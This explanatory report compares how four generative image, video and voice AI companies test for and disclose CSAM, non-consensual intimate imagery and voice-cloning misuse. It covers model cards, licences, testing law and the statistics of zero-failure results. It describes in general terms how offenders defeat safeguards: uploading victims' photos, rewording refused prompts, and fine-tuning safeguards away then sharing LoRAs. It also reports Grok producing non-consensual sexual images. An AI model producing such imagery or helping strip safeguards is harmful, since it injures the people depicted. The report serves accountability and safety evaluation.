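# What image, video and voice AI startups say about misuse testing when they release models

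## The companies, their documents and three kinds of misuse

Generative AI models turn a written instruction, a photograph or a voice recording into new images, video or speech. Film studios, advertisers and call centres use them every day. Other people use them to make sexual images of children, fake nudes of classmates, or phone calls in somebody else's voice. Misuse testing is meant to show, preferably before release, how easily a model produces such material. Developers differ widely in how much they publish about it.

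Stability AI, Black Forest Labs, Runway and ElevenLabs are useful to compare because they distribute their products in different ways. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs release open weights, which are model files that anyone can download, run and modify. Runway and ElevenLabs sell their tools as hosted services that run on their own servers.

### The four companies

Stability AI became known in 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. The London company later added open models for video, 3D and audio, according to SiliconANGLE's *Major record labels, AMD back $76M round for Stability AI*. Its newest audio family, from May 2026, has three open models and a paid one. Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, reported that the company had raised $232 million since a new chief executive took over in June 2024 and had not disclosed a valuation. The company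 now sells mainly to professionals in music, gaming and entertainment.

Black Forest Labs, whose team helped develop Stable Diffusion, launched in August 2024 with the image model FLUX.1. It has offices in Freiburg and San Francisco. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that the company had 100 employees in October 2026, had raised more than $450 million and was valued at $3.25 billion in December 2025. In October 2026, the company released the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein, which can generate and edit images on a home computer with 8 GB of graphics memory. Businesses can also pay to use the model on the company's servers.

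Runway, a New York company founded in 2018, is best known for video. According to TMTPost's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*, it had annual recurring revenue of $200 million, a valuation of $5.3 billion and about 382 employees in September 2026. Its home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, advertises a cloud-based suite for video, images and audio with more than 60 million users. Runway also released open weights for a robot-control model in November, so not all of its models are hosted only (*Praxis-1 Is Now Available*, 2026).

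ElevenLabs makes synthetic speech, tools for voice cloning (using recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them) and voice agents that talk to a business's customers. It is by far the most valuable of the companies that disclose a figure. ElevenLabs (2026) announced a valuation of $22 billion in September and said its agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* that by late November the company was in early talks to raise money at a $33 billion valuation and had annual recurring revenue of $700 million. Customers access its models through its own platform.

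### What they publish, and for whom

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits and risks. Its main readers are engineers deciding whether to build on the model. A launch post is a company's article announcing a new model. Companies write it largely to show customers, journalists and investors what the model can do.

A safety page is a standing web page about a company's general practice, and its likely readers are worried users, corporate buyers and reporters. ElevenLabs' *Safety*, a typical example, states that the company red-teams its models before release. Red teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it produce prohibited output. The page doesn't state how many attempts the testers made on which model, or how often they succeeded.

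Transparency reports cover a period, usually a year, and are most useful to regulators and child-protection groups. *Stable Safety*, Stability AI's safety page, refers readers to an annual report of this kind. System cards are the long safety reports that large language model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish with a major release. Outside researchers and policy staff read them closely.

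Some informative documents fit none of these types. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) is a research article on misuse testing across five models. Runway's fullest account of one harm is McDowell's *Our Approach to Child Safety* (2026), a policy article that isn't tied to any model. This matters because outsiders can check a claim about a named model by testing that model, but a claim about general practice gives them little to check.

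### Three kinds of misuse

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery, including AI-generated imagery, of the sexual abuse or sexualisation of children. An offender can use AI to make new scenes of a child from existing abuse images, or to turn an innocent photograph of a child into a sexual one. Thorn (2024), a US charity that works against child sexual abuse, describes both practices and argues that images of wholly invented children also do harm. One reason is that police have to search suspected CSAM for children who are in danger now, and every convincing synthetic image makes that search longer. Reports in the United States in 2023 contained more than 104 million files of suspected CSAM. Thorn also fears that people will come to see images of invented children as harmless because no child took part in making them.

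Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of a real person, made or shared without their consent. In tests commissioned by Black Forest Labs, human labellers judged whether the person in a picture was undressed and whether that person could be identified from the prompt, an uploaded photograph or general knowledge. NCII differs from other nudity in that the person is recognisable, and may face humiliation or blackmail over an event that never took place. For CSAM, the labellers looked at apparent age, nudity and sexual features, and no real child had to be recognisable.

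Voice impersonation harms both the person whose voice is copied and the listener who believes it. Fraud is the obvious use, but in early 2023 pranksters also made celebrities' cloned voices say offensive things. Impersonation is also harder to recognise from the output alone. A request for money in a daughter's voice contains no forbidden word or sound, and it is wrong because the daughter never agreed to it. Checks on consent and identity therefore matter more here than content filters. ElevenLabs blocks the cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices, and it requires technical verification before customers can use its Professional Voice Cloning tool.

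In all of these cases a single success can cause serious harm, such as an image used to blackmail a teenager or a call that empties a bank account. People can copy an image without limit, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. A violation rate, the share of test prompts for which a model produces prohibited output, therefore has to be considered together with the number of attempts. If the rate is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a rate of 1 percent, a hundred attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. Real offenders do better than this because they learn from each refusal and change the wording. A low rate does not put the material out of reach, but it deters casual users and gives a hosted service time to notice persistent ones.

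### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can intervene at four points, starting with the training data. They can use hash matching to compare files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and classifiers (models that sort content into categories) to find material that nobody has catalogued yet. In 2023, Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

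Removing known CSAM from training data is not enough, because some models can combine what they have learned about adult sexual content with what they have learned about children. Stability AI has promised to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in its training data. Black Forest Labs filters out several categories of nude and pornographic material. Runway claims to go further; McDowell writes that it keeps sexual content of both minors and adults out of training. Stability AI's safety page limits its claim about filtered training data to versions of Stable Diffusion "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which excludes any version it made with others.

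After the main training run, companies can fine-tune a model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Black Forest Labs does this in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, for both text prompts and requests to alter an uploaded picture. A model trained this way may ignore a prohibited request, crop the image or obscure part of it.

Filters outside the model screen the request, any uploaded file and the finished output, and can stop the process at each step. Runway scans everything its users upload against databases of known CSAM and uses a classifier to detect CSAM that isn't in them. The last safeguard is monitoring, in which staff review what the filters flag, ban accounts and report CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Hosted services can also attach provenance marks, which are metadata or watermarks showing that AI made the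 content.

Downloading changes the value of each safeguard:

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | Once someone has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Shapes every output | Remains in the model, but a user can add the missing material through fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning before release | Shapes every output | Remains until a user trains it away |
| Filters on requests and outputs | The company runs and updates them | The user decides whether to run them |
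| Monitoring | The company sees requests and can ban accounts | The company sees only what surfaces in public |

Removing a model's built-in safeguards takes some skill. But only one person has to do it, because they can share the result as a LoRA, a small add-on file that others load with the original model.

Licences fill part of the gap. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open models, and the licences for the most capable ones require their use. The company also sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. But it can enforce a licence only against people it can find, and it released the two smallest models in its FLUX.2 family under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no filter requirement. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it cannot fully withdraw every copy of a released model if a weakness is found later. Its chief executive, Robin Rombach,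 made a similar admission to heads of government in a speech the company published as *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026).

Rombach still supports releasing weights because he thinks businesses should be able to build their own AI systems instead of renting them from a handful of firms. Stability AI also makes a safety argument, that researchers and authorities can inspect an open model for themselves. This is an advantage, since anyone can test the model on their own computer without the developer's permission. But finding a flaw this way does not fix the copies people already have, whereas a hosted service can change its filters the day after someone finds a way around them. The developer of an open model has its best chance to prevent misuse before release, so its pre-release tests matter more and the public has more reason to want the results.

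### The Safety by Design principles

The closest thing to a common standard is Safety by Design, a set of voluntary principles that ten companies, including Stability AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to in April 2024. Thorn wrote the principles with some of the ten companies and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with technology and society. They cover three stages of a model's life.

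Under "develop", companies agree to keep CSAM out of training data, stress-test models throughout development to see whether they can produce it, and work on provenance marks with deliberate misuse in mind. Under "deploy", they agree to combat abusive content in their services, assess models before hosting them, for instance by red teaming or a phased release, and give outside developers information about child safety. Under "maintain", they agree to remove models and "nudifying" services built for abuse, pay for research, and keep safeguards up to date as offenders change their methods.

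Thorn qualifies the testing commitment with the phrase "within the bounds of law". A tester who gets a model to produce CSAM may have committed a crime, whatever the purpose. McDowell attaches a similar condition to Runway's tests. Stability AI says in its own version of the pledge, *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, that it will work with law enforcement agencies where possible so that it can test legally.

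The principles are weaker on disclosure than on testing. Signatories agree to publish their progress, and Thorn has followed up with progress reports. Signatories also agree to "endeavor" to include a child safety section in the information about their models. That section is supposed to describe the steps the developer took, so a company could meet the standard without publishing a violation rate. Stability AI made a firmer promise by specifically committing to a child safety section in its model cards and to annual transparency reports from 2025. Thorn has since written a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that adds new practices to the principles. Thorn argues that such technical standards make third-party audits possible.

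The other three companies have weaker public ties to the principles. McDowell wrote in May 2026 that Runway's approach "closely aligns" with them, which describes the company's practice but is not a signature. Black Forest Labs says its safeguards incorporate best practices from Thorn, the US standards institute NIST and the British communications regulator Ofcom. ElevenLabs is not among the signatories that Thorn (2025) named that March, and its safety page mentions no such commitment. It may have joined since, but there is no public sign of it.

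Signing the principles would address only some of the ways a voice company's product could be misused. The principles cover sexual harm to children and extend to audio training data, but they contain no promise about fake nudes of adults or scams that use a cloned voice to ask someone's parents for money.

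## What model cards and launch posts say on the day of release

Many people who use a new model will never read more about its safety than the model card or launch post. A useful card or post would cover which kinds of misuse the company considered, whether anyone tested for them, who tested and how, what they found, and what risk remains. A company can name a harm with almost no effort. Publishing a test result is a bigger step because outsiders can then repeat the test and compare their results.

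Stability AI has promised a child safety section in its model cards. Black Forest Labs' cards for the FLUX.2 family have a similar section on both child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery. The company rewrote it several times within a few months, and the later versions contain fewer facts.

### The FLUX.2 cards

In November 2025, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 dev, its largest open-weights image model of that generation, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The software company Unsloth reprints the model card in full in *FLUX.2-dev*, its copy of the release. The card lists eight measures, from filtering the training data to monitoring after release, and two of them concern testing.

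During development, outside testers tried to obtain CSAM and NCII from checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. They used text alone and text with one or several uploaded pictures. In response, Black Forest Labs trained the model further. Just before release, an outside party tested the final candidate and compared it with other open-weights models, using about 2,800 prompts in total. The company approved the release based on those findings.

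This describes the testing process fairly well. Readers learn that the tests came early enough to change the model, and that the testers tried uploaded photographs as well as text. Testing with photographs matters for NCII because an offender often starts from a picture of the victim.

Black Forest Labs gives much less detail about the results. It reports "high resilience" and says the model did better than leading open-weights models, but it gives no violation rate and names neither the tester nor the rival models. A model can do better than its rivals and still often produce abuse imagery, if the rivals produce it more often. The card also omits how many times the testers tried each prompt, who judged the pictures, and what counted as a failure.

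Even the figure of 2,800 prompts is hard to interpret. A model with a true violation rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing all *n* independent test prompts, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. A model that passes every prompt could therefore still have a violation rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. If FLUX.2 dev alone faced all 2,800 prompts and never failed, the upper limit on its violation rate would be about 0.1 percent.

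But the total includes the comparison with other models. If seven models shared the prompts equally, and the testers divided each share evenly between CSAM and NCII and between text and image attacks, each combination would get 100 prompts. Even with no failures in those 100 prompts, a model's true violation rate could still be 3 percent, and at that rate someone who made a hundred attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Seven is only an illustration, because the card doesn't include the number of models. It doesn't include the number of failures either, so a reader can't do the real calculation.

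Black Forest Labs used the same findings to approve FLUX.2 pro, which it sells through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to a hosted model). The card gives a result for dev but not for pro. Filters in front of the hosted model may well make it safer in practice, but the published result doesn't show whether they do.

In January 2026, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 klein, a set of smaller and faster models. Most of the safety section in the model card, *FLUX.2-klein-base-4B*, repeats the dev card word for word, including the claim of high resilience. The section omits the prompt count and a statement that the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they use filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs wrote in the dev card that it applies several filters on the API for pro, but in the klein card it wrote that it "may apply" several filters on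 its hosted services.

The dev card ends its list with a paragraph on monitoring, takedown requests and bans. The klein card replaces this with a paragraph that begins by saying the company takes safety seriously and then gives an email address. It still mentions the reporting relationships with child protection organisations. The klein card doesn't mention monitoring, but Black Forest Labs described its monitoring of both hosted services and the open developer community in a post the next month, so the omission doesn't prove that the company had stopped.

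The card for klein 4B Base also recommends the model for fine-tuning and LoRA training because it is the full version and keeps the most flexibility. The safety section doesn't say whether the built-in safeguards survive such training. Black Forest Labs acknowledged in February that its outside evaluation could not directly measure this.

A later variant, 9B-KV, makes editing several reference pictures up to 2.5 times faster by processing them once and storing the result. The safety section of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 9B-KV* is down to one short paragraph and a contact address. The company states that it evaluated and mitigated risks including CSAM and NCII before releasing the variant, and refers readers to its February post for details.

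A central post lets the company make corrections in one place, and this one is more informative than any of the cards because it names Cinder as the outside tester and gives comparative results. However, it reports on five models and leaves out 9B-KV, a variant that works on uploaded photographs, the input an offender would use to undress a real person. A reader who follows the link finds evidence about closely related models and has to assume that it also applies to 9B-KV.

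The decline in detail is clearer in comparison with an older card. NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev* reprints the text for FLUX.1 Kontext, an earlier editing model. For that release, Black Forest Labs reported that outside evaluations had covered 21 checkpoints of the pro and dev versions. The FLUX.2 dev card gives a prompt count but no checkpoint count, the klein card gives neither, and the 9B-KV card has a link. The testing itself may have improved over this period, but the models' own pages showed users less of it.

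Outsiders can check a few of the claims. Black Forest Labs credits the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery online, with helping it filter known CSAM from training data. IWF (2025) announced in March that the company had joined as a member and would get access to its specialised tools. The announcement confirms the membership and the access to tools, but not how well the filtering worked. Outsiders can't check the data directly either. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry, which rates how open the dev release is, says it found no list of data sources.

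Companies also write cards for other developers' models that they distribute. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, a card for a Black Forest Labs model, lists the training, testing and evaluation data as undisclosed and warns that the model may produce offensive or inappropriate content. It doesn't mention CSAM or NCII, and it links to the developer's mitigations instead of describing them. It tells users to use content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls, while Black Forest Labs' own card only encourages deployers to use filters.

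### Which licences require filters

That difference in wording comes with a legal one. Black Forest Labs released models in the same family under very different licences, which are binding, unlike the descriptions in a model card.

| Model and use | Licence | Filters or review of outputs | Rules on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev, non-commercial | FLUX Non-Commercial License | Required | Bans CSAM and NCII |
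| FLUX.2 dev, commercial, on the customer's own servers | Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms | Required | Bans unlawful content |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B, non-commercial | FLUX Non-Commercial License | Required | Bans CSAM and NCII |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B, any use | Apache 2.0 | Encouraged in the card | None in the licence |

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to maintain filters that prevent unlawful content, whether the company's own or someone else's, or to make sure outputs are reviewed before anyone distributes or displays them. Its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* set the same choice for businesses that run the dev models themselves. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, the launch post for the klein models, the non-commercial licence is the one the company already used for dev, renamed and with no material changes.

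The choice between filters and review makes sense for a film studio whose staff look at every frame anyway, but it does little to prevent misuse by someone working alone. A person who chooses review has to check images only before sharing them, so images kept on their own computer never need checking. The licence still bans making CSAM or NCII, but it doesn't require that person to use a filter.

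The licence also bars users from circumventing the company's protections or enabling functions that the model disables, which matters more for open weights than the filter rule does. On a plain reading, this forbids training away the built-in safeguards. The restrictions extend to every modified version, and any breach ends the licence automatically. Black Forest Labs offers its own filters with no warranty that they work, and users who fail to install required filters must cover the company's losses from resulting claims.

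All of this depends on knowing who the users are. Hugging Face visitors must share their contact details and accept the licence before downloading FLUX.2 dev from the official page. Unsloth republished the unmodified weights so that people could skip this step. The licence allows others to share copies for non-commercial purposes if they include its terms, which Unsloth did. The terms therefore still apply to people who download Unsloth's copy, but Black Forest Labs doesn't learn who they are, and its random checks were only meant for known deployers.

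Most of the contractual duties don't apply to klein 4B, because its Apache 2.0 licence has no rules on what people make with the software. The card lists forbidden uses, including exploiting minors and creating NCII, but adds that nothing in it restricts or modifies the licence. *Can I use the API for a commercial application?*, a Black Forest Labs help page from June 2026, summarises the position for commercial users as "fully open, no restrictions". A business that runs klein 4B without filters therefore breaks no promise to Black Forest Labs, though criminal law and the rules of any website that hosts the model still apply.

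If one considers only how widely each model will spread, the klein models should have the stricter licence. Black Forest Labs expected them to get the most use on people's own machines, and the card for klein 4B Base showed 229,349 downloads in a month. The company could defend the looser licence by pointing out that the klein models had the fewest vulnerabilities in its outside tests. That is a reasonable argument, but it relies entirely on the safeguards inside the model, and the tests did not measure how well those resist fine-tuning.

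### Launch posts from FLUX 3 to FLUX 3.1

FLUX 3 generates images, video and sound. In July 2026, Black Forest Labs opened the video model to early users and promised in *FLUX 3* (2026) that each capability would go through an early access phase for feedback and "rigorous safety-testing". The FLUX.2 cards had described completed tests, but this promise was about future ones, and the first customers were already using the product when the company made it.

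Testing during early access can be sensible for a hosted model, and the Safety by Design principles allow it. For any open version of FLUX 3, the promise would have full value only if the tests ended and the company acted on the results before it published the files.

FLUX 3's new functions also need new tests. The model can animate a still photograph, move a person from an existing clip into a different scene, and generate speech in several languages, in clips of up to 20 seconds. An evaluation of still images, such as the one for FLUX.2, is of little use for assessing fake videos in which a recognisable person moves and talks.

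Black Forest Labs was much more exact about quality. It called its evaluations preliminary but still reported that viewers preferred FLUX 3 to Runway's Gen-4.5 in 77 percent of comparisons and to Luma's Ray 3.2 in 93 percent. Companies could publish early violation rates with a similar warning.

Black Forest Labs then released the first open weights for image generation in the FLUX 3 family in October. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) promotes LoRA training support from the first day and ready-made fine-tuning recipes, and it reports generation times to the hundredth of a second. The model accepts up to ten reference images. It came under the FLUX Kommunity License, so the filter rules for FLUX.2 may not carry over.

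Eight days later, Move the Needle reported that Black Forest Labs said it had filtered the training data, done targeted safety training and commissioned Cinder to evaluate both versions of the model. This is better than the FLUX.2 cards in one respect, because the tester's name was public within days rather than three months later. The report doesn't give the number of prompts or any results.

Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a new feature that lets users brush over part of a picture and describe what should replace it, while the rest stays the same. The company suggests using it to swap outfits and shows an example in which a hiker's hat and jacket change. Undressing somebody in a photograph is technically a similar edit, so misuse tests for this model should include masks, which the FLUX.2 cards do not list among their attacks. Companies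 can also license FLUX weights and fine-tune them on their own servers with help from Black Forest Labs' engineers, so testing only the hosted version would not cover every way customers use the model.

### Runway's Gen-4 and ElevenLabs' Eleven v4

Video and voice companies have a different habit. They explain safety on separate pages and use the launch post to sell the model.

Runway's launch page for the video model Gen-4, as it stood in August 2026, does not mention safety or misuse. The only testing it mentions is a collection of short films that Runway made to test the model's ability to tell stories. The main selling point is that a user, such as a director filming several scenes, can keep a character consistent in any location or lighting from one reference image, without extra training. This also means that one photograph may be enough to put a real person into a video without their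 consent.

Runway does discuss misuse in general, as McDowell's article on child safety shows. But neither document says whether anyone tested Gen-4 before its release, or what they found.

The relevant harm for ElevenLabs is impersonation, and the company's newest speech model makes convincing impersonation easier. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes a new method for capturing a speaker's identity. A voice recorded in one language can now speak more than 90 others with a native accent. The faster version, Eleven v4 Turbo, starts speaking after a median of about 150 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a live phone call. These improvements are useful for customer service and audiobooks, but they would also help someone pose as a relative in distress.

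The post's table of contents has a heading on "more authentic, consistent voice cloning" and none on safety, though the cloning section may mention consent. ElevenLabs says on its general safety page, which isn't about v4, that it red-teams models before release.

The launch post has plenty of evidence about the model's quality. ElevenLabs ran blind listening tests against competing models and reported that about 75 percent of listeners preferred v4. A comparable misuse test would involve trying to clone a set of voices without permission and reporting how many attempts the safeguards blocked.

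The following table compares four model cards and Runway's launch page:

| Document | Misuse named | Misuse testing | Tester | Method | Result | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev card, November 2025 | CSAM, NCII | Yes, internal and external | Not named | Types of attack, about 2,800 prompts | "High resilience", no rate | Mentioned, not described |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B Base card, January 2026 | CSAM, NCII | Yes, internal and external | Not named | Types of attack, no prompt count | "High resilience", no rate | Mentioned, not described |
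| FLUX.2 klein 9B-KV card, after February 2026 | CSAM, NCII | Yes, in one sentence | Not named | Link to a post | None | Not mentioned |
| NVIDIA's card for FLUX.2 klein 4B | None of the three | Not mentioned | None | None | None | General warning about offensive output |
| Runway's Gen-4 launch page | None | Not mentioned | None | None | None | Not mentioned |

None of the five documents reports a test for impersonation. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence forbids violating people's rights over digital replicas of themselves, and the klein 4B card rules out deceptive content, but the tests in the company's cards covered only child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Those categories don't include a convincing fake picture of a politician taking a bribe or a colleague at a rally.

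### What can be inferred from release documents

Release documents show what a company chose to tell its users and customers, and what it thinks will persuade them. Companies give exact figures for speed, price and quality because buyers compare them, and a company that leaves them out looks weak. Few buyers compare violation rates. An exact rate above zero could also end up in a headline, while a phrase like "high resilience" is unlikely to, so a company that tests carefully has some reason to publish the phrase and withhold the rate.

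Model cards and launch posts published on the day of release are poor evidence of what was tested. A reader of the FLUX.2 dev card could have suspected that the outside evaluation was a formality, because the card didn't name the evaluator. Three months later the company named the tester and described the attacks in some detail, so the work was more substantial than the card suggested. A card can also suggest more testing than took place, because a sentence about red teaming can look the same whether two people spent an afternoon on it or a specialist firm spent months.

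A company may also put relevant facts in documents that few users would open. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, revised in June 2026, covers the FLUX family and states that the company filters for harmful and illegal content and uses some of its data to develop and test safety mitigations. In an August summary of FLUX 3's training data, Black Forest Labs (2026) names one of the public datasets used, a collection of first-person video called Egocentric-100K. Neither document is a substitute for test results, but together they show that the company has disclosed some information about FLUX 3's training data outside the launch post.

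Companies edit model cards and launch posts after release, so the current page may differ from the release-day version. The file list in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* shows that the company changed the file containing the card about two days after launch. ElevenLabs last updated its v4 post three weeks after publishing it. Such edits may just fix a typo or a link, or they may add or remove a safety claim, and a reader who sees only the current page can't tell which. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a card, so outsiders can compare them. For an ordinary launch post, they need a dated copy saved at the time.

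## Results the developers report from their own tests

To publish a violation rate for CSAM, a company has to try to make its model produce CSAM. If the attempt works, the tester may have committed a crime, and the company's computers may hold an illegal image. The tester can't safely save the image or show it to colleagues, as they could with dangerous advice from a chatbot.

This legal problem affects what developers test and publish. Stability AI tests its models with requests for sexual images of adults and uses the results to draw conclusions about sexual images of children. Runway has published accuracy figures for a content filter but no misuse results for its models. ElevenLabs has much less of a legal problem because its main risk is impersonation, but its safety page gives no results either.

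### Why testing for CSAM is legally risky

Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that US federal law did not protect companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce CSAM. Some states do protect them. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a state exemption doesn't prevent a federal prosecution.

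Testers also can't be sure which AI-generated sexual images of children are illegal, or know in advance which kind a prompt will produce. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the US Constitution protects some AI-generated CSAM as free speech but does not protect, for example, fake pornographic images of teenage girls. According to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a guide by the law firm Traverse Legal, images of wholly invented children are illegal under one federal statute if they are legally obscene. Prosecutors have used that statute against a man accused of making such images with Stable Diffusion.

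Legal uncertainty slows even specialists. Thorn's engineers rely on partners who have permission to store and review CSAM, and they have to wait for those partners' feedback when a model performs badly. One engineer told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor, a law that would shield companies from prosecution for this kind of testing. A Justice Department letter or an executive order could also help, but a later administration could withdraw either one. The department set a precedent in computer security in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith researchers under a federal hacking law. Because offenders might pose as safety testers, Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors. That would help Stability AI or Runway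 but leave out academics who test open models on their own.

In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of people without their consent. Pfefferkorn then called for immediate congressional hearings, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agreed that the law should change but doubted that xAI much wanted a safer model. A safe harbor would let willing companies test properly but would not require others to. Congress does not appear to have passed one. A bill that Senator Cornyn's office promoted in July 2025 covers screening training data for CSAM, not testing finished models.

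The UK has gone further, although its change is incomplete. Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM is a crime there, and the Internet Watch Foundation pointed out in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that a tester could commit it by accident. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a letter to another member of the House of Lords, that the law blocked companies from testing for CSAM or exposed them to significant legal risk. He argued that developers therefore couldn't tell when a safeguard failed or check whether a fix had worked.

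Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister can make regulations that give government-authorised testers a defence when they test whether a tool can create prohibited material. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. The section also applies to extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults, so it could cover tests for NCII. When the government announced the plan in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), it named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

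Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. Testers gain no new defence until those regulations exist and a minister has authorised them. There was no sign of such regulations by early December.

The act also creates an offence, not yet in force, of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating CSAM. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, this offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. It could still affect tests of open weights, because a tester can only find out whether a model's safeguards can be trained away by trying to do it, and a successful attempt might create a tool that the offence covers. The act has a defence for work to prevent or investigate crime, but the tester would have to prove it in court. An authorisation under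 section 111 could offer firmer protection.

These laws give companies a good reason to avoid direct tests for CSAM, or to say little about such tests, but they don't explain why a company would withhold the details of a lawful test.

### Stability AI's 0 percent

Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* covers April 2024 to April 2025 and includes the company's image, video, 3D and audio models. The company says it stress-tested all of its generative models for the ability to produce CSAM and found related issues in none of them. The testers used prompts for adult nudity and adult sexual activity as an indicator of this ability. The company also worked with a British police unit to test Stable Diffusion 3 before its release.

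The 0 percent could describe the models when first tested or after fixes, since Stability AI says it trains a model further whenever red teaming uncovers a harmful capability. If the company found and fixed problems, its tests can evidently detect them. If it never found any, either the models were very safe or the tests were weak.

It is also unclear how many models the percentages cover. Stability AI considers some of its audio, namely sound effects and instrument riffs, to carry no risk of child sexual exploitation. If the total includes models that make this audio, they passed without needing any safeguards.

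Stability AI also reports that it checked "a subset" of its current training data against lists of known CSAM from Thorn and the IWF and found no matches. It doesn't give the size of the subset, which greatly affects how likely the scan was to miss images. If a dataset contained five known abuse images scattered at random, a scan of a tenth of it would miss all five about 59 percent of the time. The company also filters its training data with classifiers for sexual and other unsuitable content, which could catch images that the lists miss, but it gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers.

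Stability AI promised a transparency report every year from 2025. Thorn and All Tech Is Human had recommended reporting every three months, Portnoff writes in *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report 3*. Stability AI and seven larger or better-funded signatories, including Google and OpenAI, chose to report annually instead. There was no sign of a 2026 report by early December, and Stability AI's safety page had no newer figures in November. The published results therefore don't cover any model the company finished after April 2025.

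### What prompts about adults can reveal

Testing with adult prompts makes sense, within limits. Stability AI acknowledges that some models can combine adult sexual content with what they have learned about children. If a model readily produces sexual images of adults, its developer has reason to worry and has learned this without deliberately creating CSAM. If the model can't produce them, it lacks one of the two abilities needed for that combination.

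But a model may need very little training data on a concept to combine it with another. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about an experiment that tested this with a harmless combination. Her team filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for one concept, such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. The results are preliminary, and adding glasses to a face may be easier than the combinations that matter here. Still, they are a reason for caution about a model that rarely produces adult nudity, since it may have learned enough to combine nudity with something else.

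The adult prompts also don't test whether a model has learned to generate abuse images directly from such images in its training data, which can happen whether or not it draws nude adults well. To prevent this, Stability AI relies on a scan of part of the training data for known abuse images and on classifiers that may catch others.

Pose, clothing and framing can sexualise an image of a child without any nudity, so a model that refuses every request for a naked adult might still produce such an image. Stability AI also doesn't say whether its testers uploaded photographs, although offenders turn innocent pictures of real children into sexual ones.

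The proxy can also overstate the risk. A developer might allow artistic nudity but separately train the model never to sexualise anyone who looks young. Tests using prompts about adults would flag this model as dangerous without checking the safeguard meant to protect children.

For open-weight models, a test result describes the model only as it was on the day of release. Offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, and this can add whatever the original model lacked. Stability AI's adult prompts are useful for identifying early on a model that needs more work, but a model that passes them still needs other checks.

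### How many prompts a zero needs

Stability AI's 0 percent figure is a share of models, and the company doesn't say how many prompts it tried on each one. Without that number, readers can't tell how thoroughly a passing model was tested.

Statisticians call the 3/*n* limit from the FLUX.2 example the rule of three. If a model passes all of 300 independent prompts, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true violation rate is about 1 percent.

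| Prompts with no failures | Highest violation rate the test leaves open | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | About 1% | About 63% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1% |

A company could truthfully report "0 percent" for a model in any of these rows. A patient offender could easily misuse the model in the first row, while the model in the last row would frustrate most people.

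The rule also applies only if the prompts are independent and resemble what offenders would try. Three hundred rewordings of one request give much less information than 300 different requests, because a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse many of the others. A test made up of blunt requests gives little evidence of how the model would respond to someone who has spent weeks learning which phrases get through.

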